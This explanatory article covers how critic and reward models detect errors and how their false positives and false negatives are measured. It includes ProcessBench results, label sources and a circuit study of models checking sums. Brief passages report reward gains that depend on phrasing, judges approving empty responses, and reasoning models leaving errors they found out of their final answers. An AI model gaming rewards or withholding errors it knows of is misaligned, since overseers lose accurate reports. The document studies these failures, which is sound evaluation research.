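# How critic models find errors in text and model outputs, and where they flag too much or too little

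## What a critic model is and how its mistakes are counted

A critic model is a trained model that reads a piece of work, usually along with the task it answers, and reports errors in it. The work may be a sum, a proof, a program, a scientific paper, or an answer from another language model. Most current critics are large language models, which developers either prompt to find faults or train further to do so. A critic can point a human reviewer to a problem, pick the best of several candidate answers, filter data, or supply the reward for training another model by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by scores). Its usefulness in any of these roles depends on what share of the real errors it finds and what share of its reports are correct.

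In a made-up example, a question asks how many pencils a school has left if it buys 14 boxes of 24 and hands out 150, and what the rest are worth at 20 cents each. The answer gives 14 × 24 = 326, then 326 − 150 = 176 pencils left, worth $3.52. A critic returns three comments, or flags. The first correctly changes 14 × 24 to 336. The second is that the answer switches from cents to dollars without comment, which is true but too minor to be useful. Such a comment is usually called a nitpick, and OpenAI defines nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". The third changes 326 − 150 to 166, but the subtraction was already right, so the critic has invented a problem. The critic also misses the misplaced decimal point in the value of the 176 pencils, which should be $35.20.

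A real critique can mix valid objections with overstated ones. CriticGPT, a critic for computer code built at OpenAI, reviewed a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function only checked whether the file's path began with that string, and the critic correctly objected that a directory with a similar name would get through. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who print this critique in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, note that the model overstated its other points. Their raters score separately, on a scale of one to seven, whether a critique found a particular known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick and whether it contains a "fake problem". A single overall grade would hide the difference between a critique that finds a serious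 bug but adds a false claim and one that offers two harmless quibbles.

### One score, a label for each step, or a written critique

Critics produce different kinds of output, which determines how they can be checked. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys reward models, which are critics that express a judgement as a number. The simplest kind, an outcome reward model, takes the problem and the complete response and returns one score. When answers are either right or wrong, training and testing the model require only one label per response, which can often come from an answer key. A low score for the pencil answer would be correct even if the critic gave it for a bad reason, and it would not show where the error is.

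A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Testing it requires a label for every step, which costs more and requires deciding what the label means. Suppose a solution includes the step 326 − 150 = 176, which is valid arithmetic but uses a wrong number. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for correctness, under which this step passes, from labels for value, which estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from that point. Under a value label, the step would probably fail. Two critics could therefore disagree about this step even if each agreed perfectly with its own labels. Developers have also used several ways of deciding where one step ends and the next begins.

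Other critics write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models in three formats on the same kind of problem: a yes or no on the final answer, a verdict on each step, and a written rationale before each step's verdict. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes models that write a verification of the whole answer and then give a single verdict. The final verdict is as easy to check as any other label, but the written text is harder to check. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a test of critics that handle images as well as text, counts how often the verdict matches the true label, and separately has a judge grade the written critique from 0 to 10 against a reference critique whose score is fixed at 8. McAleese and colleagues showed their raters a description of the known bug and asked whether the critique had found it. Both methods add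 a second judge, which also makes errors.

### What counts as an error

An error is a departure from some standard, and the critic does not always have access to that standard. It can tell that 14 × 24 = 326 is wrong from the rules of arithmetic and the figures on the page. But if an essay states that a report found a fall of 12%, the critic needs the report to check the claim, and whether a program that rounds prices down is faulty depends on its specification. Sometimes the standard is what the author means. "I lived in Lyon for six years" is good English if the author has left Lyon, but a mistake if the author still lives there. The cases that follow run roughly in this order, from arithmetic to grammar correction. A critic without access to the standard can still judge whether the work looks plausible, but a false statement may look plausible too.

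Even for mathematics, someone has to choose the standard for correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, gives the example of a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps. A critic that approves this work is right if the standard is the final answer, but has missed an error if the standard is valid reasoning.

### Surface cues and structural checks

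A critic can reach a correct verdict by responding to a surface cue or by performing a structural check. A surface cue is a feature, such as wording, length or repeated numbers, that tends to accompany errors but does not make the work wrong. In a structural check, the verdict depends on what the work says or does. For example, the critic might multiply 14 by 24 again, trace a program line by line, or compare a claim with its source. Ordinary test items rarely show which method the critic used, because careless work often contains both errors and surface cues.

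The basic test is to change either the wording or the correctness of an answer and hold the other fixed. If the pencil answer is reworded but still contains 326, the flag should stay. If 326 is replaced with 336, the figures that depend on it are corrected, and every other word is kept, the flag should go. Gupta and Joshi report a result from changing only the wording. When researchers trained a model with a process reward model as its source of reward, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the model's responses, so that part of the gain had depended on phrasing. The survey also reports a cruder failure, in which language-model judges approved responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase and contained nothing a structural check could examine. The older open model Llama-3-70B approved them 80.6% of the time on average, against 6.0% for OpenAI's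 o1.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether language models acting as recommenders notice a false premise in a user's request. It uses pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, only one of which contains a false premise. In one pair, the sound request gives a book's publisher as The New Press, which the catalogue confirms, while the flawed request gives Harvard University Press and is otherwise identical. Eleven models answered 400 such pairs, for a total of 4,400 comparisons. In 49.05% of these, the model objected to the flawed request but not to the sound one.

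Both tests are necessary because a critic that never flags anything passes every rewording test, and one that reacts to any unfamiliar phrase may do well on the altered twins. Passing both rules out only the cues that the experimenter thought to vary.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose each test item either contains an error or does not, and the critic either flags it or does not. This gives four counts: errors the critic flags (true positives, TP), error-free items it flags (false positives, FP), errors it misses (false negatives, FN), and error-free items it does not flag (true negatives, TN).

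- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of errors that the critic flags: TP / (TP + FN)
- False-alarm rate, the share of error-free items that the critic flags: FP / (FP + TN)
- Wrong-flag share, the share of all flags that are wrong: FP / (TP + FP), or one minus precision

In the pencil example, the critic found one of two errors, so its recall is 50%. Its precision is two thirds if the nitpick counts as a correct flag, and one third if only flags worth reading count. Published figures depend on such choices more than one might expect.

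The false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean passages that get flagged, is easy to confuse with the wrong-flag share, which is the share of flags that are wrong. The two can be very different. Suppose 100 of 2,000 passages contain an error, and a critic catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the clean passages. It raises 80 correct flags and 95 wrong ones (5% of 1,900), so 54% of its flags are wrong and its precision is 46%. The same critic's precision would change if errors were more or less common.

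| Of 2,000 passages, share with an error | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with an error | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right flags (recall 80%) | 16 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong flags (false-alarm rate 5%) | 99 | 95 | 50 |
| Precision | 14% | 46% | 94% |
| Wrong-flag share | 86% | 54% | 6% |

With recall r, false-alarm rate a and a share p of items containing an error, precision equals rp / (rp + a(1 − p)). When p is small, wrong flags on clean items, the a(1 − p) term, make up most of the denominator. To reach 90% precision in the middle column, the critic could wrongly flag only about nine of the 1,900 clean passages, a false-alarm rate just under 0.5%.

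Many test sets contain errors and non-errors in equal numbers. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), which studies models that misquote figures from tables, tests its critics on 3,600 response segments chosen to balance the two. This is a reasonable way to compare critics with each other, but the precision it yields would not carry over to a setting where misquotations are rare.

Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a critic that never flags anything is right about 95% of the 2,000 passages, while the critic in the middle column is right about 1,885, or 94%. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low. In grammar correction, they prefer F0.5, which gives precision more weight. F1 also has a second meaning. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measures accuracy separately on correct and erroneous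 items, because correct items often outnumber erroneous ones, and calls the harmonic mean of those two numbers F1. The score of ProcessBench, a benchmark for mathematical solutions, is also this kind of F1. The critic in the middle column has an F1 of 58% by the usual definition and 87% by the second.

Recall alone is a weak measure of a critic, since a critic can raise it by flagging more. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to catch a bug, and that longer critiques also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. For this reason, *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of flawed inputs for models that read both text and images, reports the false-alarm rate alongside precision. It notes that models with higher recall can produce more false alarms on valid inputs.

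Calculating the false-alarm rate requires a count of true negatives. These can be counted when a critic judges individual passages, steps or whole answers, but not when it comments freely on a twenty-page paper, because nobody can list all the wrong claims it might have made but didn't. For such critics, the best available measure is usually precision or the number of wrong flags per document.

### What papers mean by "false positive"

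Papers use "false-positive rate" in different senses, so in the worked example some would report 5% and others 54%. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a test of language models on engineering requirements, uses the term for the share of valid requirements that a model wrongly flags, which is the false-alarm rate. The median was 9% when the model judged whether a requirement was complete and 18% when it judged whether one was singular. Chen and colleagues use the term in the same way, and their models objected to 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55%.

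Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, use a different denominator. They ran AI reviewers on real scientific papers without adding errors to them, and their false-positive rate is the share of flags that a panel judged clearly false, a wrong-flag share. This rate can rise even when the critic raises fewer false flags. With a longer and more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false positives on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

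A third denominator is the whole dataset. *ACT as Human* (2025), a paper on using models to find mistakes in labelled data, reports false positives as about 5% to 15% of the dataset. The 95 wrong flags in the worked example are 4.75% by this measure.

Some papers swap the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". In reinforcement learning research, "positive" means that the critic approved an answer. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the same definitions. From here on, a false positive is a flag on something that is not an error, and a false negative is an error that the critic did not flag, whatever term the original paper used.

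Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. In their terms, a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The verifier therefore passed 33.6% of the wrong answers, so its recall in finding them was 66.4%, and it flagged 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set flagged 10.4% of the right answers and passed no wrong ones. The verifier under-flags and the checker over-flags, but a reader who mixed up the conventions would conclude the reverse.

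Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, is the same under either naming. It is 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. The index does not depend on how common errors are, but it cannot distinguish a critic that misses too many errors from one that raises too many false alarms.

### How researchers establish what is really wrong

All of these ratios require knowing where the errors are. One method is to insert an error into a work, record its location and nature, and check whether the critic mentions it. This gives a clean measure of recall, but only for the kinds of errors that people or models think to insert. Zubeldia and colleagues insert only objective errors with a definite location, and concede that the mix may not match the errors that occur naturally in papers. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted into code with bugs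 that a rater had noticed in a model's ordinary output. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

Insertion may also leave traces that a critic can learn as surface cues. McAleese and colleagues looked for this by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled with the task, which suggests that the traces were at least not obvious. The difference between artificial and real errors can still matter. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, a critic trained on synthetic errors improved on material close to its training data and got worse on financial tables and on the answers of an unfamiliar model. (CriticGPT, for its part, learned mostly from inserted bugs.)

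Natural errors, which a person or model made without being asked to, are realistic, but a collection of them contains only those that somebody noticed. These are probably the easier ones to find, so recall measured on them is likely to overstate the critic's ability. Measured precision may be too low, because a mechanical count scores a flag as wrong if it marks a real error that nobody had listed. Answer keys and automatic checkers can label natural errors with less human effort, but their labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. A perfect critic scored against such labels would appear to miss more than a third of the errors. The same survey reports that human labels can be wrong too, including about 20% of those in PRM800K, a widely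 used set of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions.

Clean controls are items without a known error. A test needs them because a critic that flags everything has perfect recall. Chen and colleagues used them to rule out indiscriminate flagging, since the models that objected to 49.45% of flawed requests objected to only 0.55% of the matching sound ones. However, a language model wrote these sound requests to be fully answerable from the evidence supplied, and another model screened them. The set therefore probably contains few untidy but valid requests, which are where most false alarms would be expected, and the rate in ordinary use may well be higher than 0.55%. Real documents are untidy enough, but they can't be guaranteed free of errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues could not count every flag on an unaltered paper as false and had to have each flag judged individually.

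Adjudication, which means judging flags after the critic raises them, works for any material and is the usual way to measure the precision of written critiques. The judges see only what the critic raised, so they learn little about what it missed. They also have trouble assessing the flags. McAleese and colleagues report that raters agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug, but less well on whether it contained nitpicks or was complete. When raters compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated code without a reference bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Obscure claims are hard to verify, so judges may accept a confident but false one.

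Language models now do much of this judging, and they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, serving as judges, are worth about two independent votes. The panel used by Zubeldia and colleagues, made up largely of language models, could rule a flag "ambiguous". These flags count towards the total but not as false positives, so the published rates are lower than they would be if every unconfirmed flag counted as a false positive.

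## Checking a sum: matching numbers or recomputing them

Single-digit addition is the simplest case for distinguishing a structural check from reliance on a surface cue, because the right method is obviously to add the numbers again. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small language models do this and traced which internal parts of the models produced the verdict. It found that the models mostly compared one written number with another. They could add correctly, but made little use of their own sum when judging someone else's.

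### The test

Each item was a short word problem with a worked solution. For example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, so 5 + 8 = 13 and she has 13 apples. The text ended with "The above reasoning is", and the model's next word, such as "valid" or "invalid", was its verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote eight templates and varied the names, objects and numbers. For each template and each of two kinds of error, they made 6,000 pairs of one erroneous and one correct solution. The error was either in the sum, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", or in the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". All the sums and wrong numbers lay between 10 and 19.

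They later added a third kind, the consistent error, which has the same wrong number in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". A critic that compares the two numbers should miss this error, but one that recomputes the sum should find it no harder to catch than before.

A pair counted as correct only if the model rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct one, so guessing each verdict at random would score about 25%.

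| Model | Parameters | Error in sum | Error in final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The model trained for mathematics was the best at the first two tasks and the worst at the third. Since it got 99% of the ordinary pairs right, it can have rejected at most about 1% of the correct solutions. Nearly all its failures in the last column must therefore be errors it missed, and its recall on consistent errors was at most about 4%. Phi-3-Mini did best on consistent errors, but its accuracy on ordinary ones varied from template to template with a standard deviation of 27 points, so its verdicts depended partly on wording.

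Consistent errors are probably also more natural. Someone who works out 5 + 8 as 16 will usually go on to write 16 apples. Solutions that get the sum wrong but then state the right number mostly come from inserting errors by hand. The mathematics model would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only mismatched numbers.

### Finding the parts that produce the verdict

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in the Qwen models, single digits. Every token passes through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in these models), and each layer updates a list of numbers for that token, called activations. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a head's attention scores measure how strongly it draws on each of them.

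Activation patching tests whether a particular component affects the output. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an erroneous solution that it correctly calls "invalid", and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the correct version of the same solution, which it calls "valid".
3. Run the correct version again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves the verdict towards "invalid" even though the solution is correct, the component carries information that affects the verdict. If the verdict doesn't change, either the component is irrelevant here or other components duplicate its function.

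Even Qwen-2.5-1.5B has about 85,000 connections between components at each token, so patching every one would take too long. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from two runs and a calculation of how sensitive the verdict is to each connection. They ranked the connections by estimated effect and kept adding them until the selected set reproduced the full model's preference between "valid" and "invalid" to within 1%. Researchers call such a set a circuit. Each template needed between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Most were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer, and the circuits for the two kinds of error shared many connections.

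### Heads that compare digits

Several attention heads in these circuits respond to whether the two written numbers agree. One, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, links each digit of the final answer to the matching digit of the sum when both numbers are 13 or both are 16. When the solution has 16 and then 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. They also found heads that respond to disagreement, and neither comparison requires adding 5 and 8.

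The researchers tested whether the consistency heads control the verdict by running each model on consistent errors and patching between two and six of these heads. They replaced the heads' attention patterns with patterns from solutions with an error only in the sum, where the numbers disagree. The paper reports that detection improved significantly in all four models from the low figures in the last column, but it charts the new accuracies without listing them. For comparison, they also patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

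The patched models answered "invalid" because they received a false signal that the two 16s differed. The answer happened to be right, but the models still weren't checking the addition, and the same signal would presumably make them reject a correct solution. This is good evidence that the verdict depends on whether the numbers match, because the text stayed the same and only a few heads changed. However, the researchers also multiplied the replacement patterns by between 3.1 and 3.4, and a signal of normal strength may have had less effect.

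### The sum arrives too late

When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models supplied the right sum every time. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, the models fail to use that sum when checking because of where in the model it is computed. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct sum from the activations at a given layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, but the model compares the written numbers in the middle layers. Within a single pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a check in layer 12 cannot use a sum that first becomes readable in a higher layer. In Phi-3-Mini, probes could already read the sum with some success in the middle layers. That model also caught more of the consistent errors than the other three, which fits the explanation, though four models provide only weak support.

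The researchers then tried supplying the sum at an earlier layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit the model is about to predict the second, so this activation should carry the 3 of 13 to the position where the solution has a 6. Accuracy on consistent errors improved by around 81%, presumably meaning percentage points, since a relative gain of that size would only take the model from 12% to 22%. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly. Phi-3-Mini and the mathematics model also improved significantly, but Llama-3.2-3B gained only modestly. This experiment is better evidence of why the models miss these errors than the patched heads are, because it appears to give the model the missing sum and not just a signal that something is wrong.

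The researchers built their circuits for judging sums only from pairs that the models had judged correctly, so the circuits could be missing parts that contribute to false negatives. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for choosing which of two names completes a sentence. The circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring attention heads that one circuit had left out raised its agreement on errors from 14% to 75%. The experiments on consistent errors are less open to this objection because they changed verdicts on items the models got wrong, but they do not rule out other causes.

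### Scoring a solution without its question

Experiments on longer solutions also suggest that critics rely on agreement between numbers, but these experiments are harder to interpret. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters score solutions to mathematics problems after removing the question, swapping it for one from another problem, or replacing its numbers with random ones. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, while replacing its numbers changed them a great deal, especially on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

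They also measured how these changes affected which answers the reward model chose. A language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems. The last two columns show results when the reward model saw no question or the wrong one.

| Reward model | Solutions to choose from | No selection | Full input | No question | Wrong question |
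|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The table partly supports this conclusion. Removing the question reduced the gain from selection by between 7% and 29%, so most of the gain came from reading the solutions alone, though the loss was not always minor. Supplying the wrong question reduced the gain by about half for the smallest reward model, by 90% for Skywork 7B and entirely for the two Llama models, so the reward models evidently did use the question when they had one.

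A critic that recomputes the sums could also do well without the question, because 5 + 8 = 16 is still wrong when the sentences about Jane's apples are removed. The test with random numbers is ambiguous too. If the question now gives Jane 7 apples at the start, a solution that adds 5 and 8 no longer answers it. A critic that solved the new problem would lower the score, but so would one that only checked whether the question's numbers appear in the solution. Xu and colleagues measured the size of each change in score but not its direction, so their results cannot confirm that the scores fell. The consistent-error test separates the two methods better, because recomputing and matching lead to opposite verdicts on "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples".

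### Larger models and written reasoning

*The Validation Gap* tested small models on easy sums, and the models gave one-word verdicts without showing any working first. In the preprint, Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote that "current LLMs" likely miss simple errors because they compute the sum late, but the published abstract limits this explanation to "smaller-sized LLMs". Work on larger models has mostly looked for internal signs of error and has not repeated the consistent-error test, so it supports some parts of their account better than others.

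The claim that the sum appears in late layers has the most support. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, another small model, as it added three-digit numbers. In the last few of its 26 layers, the probes could decode both the first digit the model was about to write and the correct first digit, each with over 90% accuracy. They could decode the two numbers being added as early as layer 5 but not the total until much later, so the probes were probably not just doing the addition themselves. Most of the detectors built on these activations predicted whether the model's first digit would be right with over 90% accuracy, on a test set split evenly between right and wrong answers. Probes trained on bare sums also detected errors in written solutions to word problems with over 80% accuracy. Asking the model to redo the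 flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) adds that models, including Llama 3.2 3B, approach the correct result layer by layer. The middle layers may therefore hold a rough estimate of the sum, which might be enough to catch an answer that is far off. The wrong answers in *The Validation Gap*, however, were all within nine of the right one.

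In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 72 billion parameters solve harder problems step by step, and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its solution had reached the wrong answer. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones. The probe for Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.98 in cross-validation on 100 problems, so a larger model can evidently hold a strong internal sign of error too.

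These probes may partly be detecting hard problems, which produce more wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In several non-reasoning models, the probes rated the wrong solutions as more suspect. They did not in the one reasoning model tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The probe's AUROC of 0.85 on that model is therefore weak evidence that the activations of reasoning models register particular errors.

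Their attempts to use the signal also failed. When they blended activations from correct solutions into new attempts in equal parts, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to zero. Bertolazzi and colleagues had more success adding activations, but their task had one step and lacked one specific number. Blending the activations of two long solutions changes far more, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

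Written reasoning could remove the timing problem. Each word or digit a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a critic that writes "5 + 8 = 13" before its verdict has the right sum available from the start of the next pass. Comparing that 13 with the solution's 16 would be a structural check, even if the same consistency heads did it. The experiment with layer 22 had a similar effect without written reasoning.

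Some evidence from reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, is consistent with this. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers, and the researchers found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. The final check in this puzzle is whether the number reached equals the target, so comparing written numbers is the correct method. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that the activations of reasoning models indicate whether an answer is correct more clearly than those of other models, but that the reasoning models often kept rechecking correct answers.

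A model may identify an error in its written reasoning but not report it to the user. In *MMPCBench*, 46% of the errors that five reasoning models identified in their reasoning were missing from the final response. The models found errors at similar rates in their reasoning but differed much more in how many of them they reported. Scoring only the final response would count every unreported error as a false negative, including those the model had found.

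## Checking mathematical solutions and proofs

A solution to a competition problem can run to ten or more steps, and any of them may contain a miscalculation, an unjustified assumption or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. Small models mostly check sums by matching the written numbers, which would find few of these errors. The critic still has almost all the information it needs, because a step's validity doesn't depend on what the writer meant. But checking these steps is much harder than checking sums, and even human experts often disagree on the most difficult problems.

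### Why critics look for the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model must find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get cos(−28°), which it turns into cos 28°. The right answer is 152. The last step applies a true fact about cosines to the wrong angle, so one checker could reasonably pass it and another reject it. *ProcessBench* avoids this dispute by asking only for the earliest error, which here is the false rule.

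Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also target the first error, but they label the solution up to each point instead of the individual steps. Once a solution contains an error, every longer portion does too, so the position of the first wrong step determines all the labels. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several other tests that ask for the first error, in mathematics and in logical reasoning. It also describes PRMBench, which labels every step with a type of error, but a language model inserted those errors and people then checked them.

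The first-error rule ignores everything after the first error, including a correction. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that current reasoning models often notice and fix their own mistakes. Their critic estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks a valid solution, and β, that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β. If a solution is valid and the next step has α = 0.9, the probability falls to 0.1. If the step after that has α = 0 and β = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.82. The first-error rule would still treat the solution as wrong, which makes more sense for grading a finished proof than for checking a model's rough working.

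### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to math problems, generated by twelve open models. The problems come from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (problems up to Olympiad level). Any errors are ones the models made while solving the problems. A critic receives the problem and the numbered steps of a solution, and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none.

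Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions. Three of them checked each one, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. They discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The experts also had reference solutions, because they had hesitated over the harder problems without them. Among the remaining solutions, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct ones from GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of the erroneous ones from Omni-MATH. The discarded solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so critics may do worse on unselected work.

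The benchmark measures accuracy separately on erroneous solutions (e) and fully correct ones (c), and its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ec / (e + c). This score doesn't distinguish a critic that misses many errors from one that wrongly flags many correct solutions. A critic with 50% accuracy on erroneous solutions and 90% on correct ones scores 0.64, and so does a critic with 90% and 50%. The first fails to locate the error in half of the erroneous solutions but wrongly flags only 10% of the correct ones, while the second wrongly flags half of the correct ones.

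Both accuracies differ from the usual measures for single items. A critic gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it points to the wrong step, so e can be lower than recall measured on whole solutions. One wrong flag in a correct solution counts as a failure, so a critic is more likely to fail on longer solutions. A critic with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step would flag 17% of correct nine-step solutions.

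Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published both accuracies for a range of critics in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The table shows their results on OlympiadBench, in percent. The last two models are their own process reward models, and the others are general language models they prompted to act as critics.

| Critic | First error located | Correct solutions passed | Score |
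|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 38.7 | 92.6 | 54.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| o1-mini | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 67.9 | 82.0 | 74.3 |

These models date from 2024 and January 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date. The comparison between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview is still useful because their scores are only three points apart, yet the first wrongly flagged 7% of the correct solutions and the second 45%.

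### Where the training labels come from

To build a process reward model, Zhang and colleagues take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small classifier that gives a score at the end of each step. They then train the model until its scores match a set of labels, and the most direct source of these is human annotation. PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels, covers only problems from MATH. Its annotators stopped at the first error, so a critic trained on it gets no examples of solutions that recover from an error.

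A cheaper method needs only the final answers. From each step, a language model completes the solution several times, eight in this case. The step is labeled correct if at least one completion (or "rollout") reaches the right answer, and wrong if all of them fail. This measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that step, so it can mislabel steps in two ways. If the model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a wrong step, perhaps because it corrects the mistake, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time, and the wrong step will be labeled correct. On a very hard problem, the model might also have only a 10% chance of success from a correct step. All eight attempts will then fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will be labeled wrong. A critic trained on these labels learns to miss errors from the first kind of mislabeling and to flag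 sound work from the second.

The third source of labels is another language model, which judges each step directly. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter critics on labels from all three sources and tested them on ProcessBench. They used two sets of rollout labels, the existing Math-Shepherd set and a larger one of their own. In the table, e and c are again the percentages of erroneous and correct solutions that the critic judged correctly.

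| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K, e | GSM8K, c | Omni-MATH, e | Omni-MATH, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
| Rollouts (new set) | 860,000 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

On the hard problems, the critic trained on Math-Shepherd correctly flagged almost no errors, while the one trained on the new rollouts wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct solutions and still rarely located an error. Noise in rollout labels can evidently make a critic flag too little or too much. The critic trained on the judge's labels was cautious and located 22.3% of the errors in Omni-MATH, although the judge itself, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, located 36.6% when prompted on the same test. Human labels gave the best overall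 result with the fewest samples.

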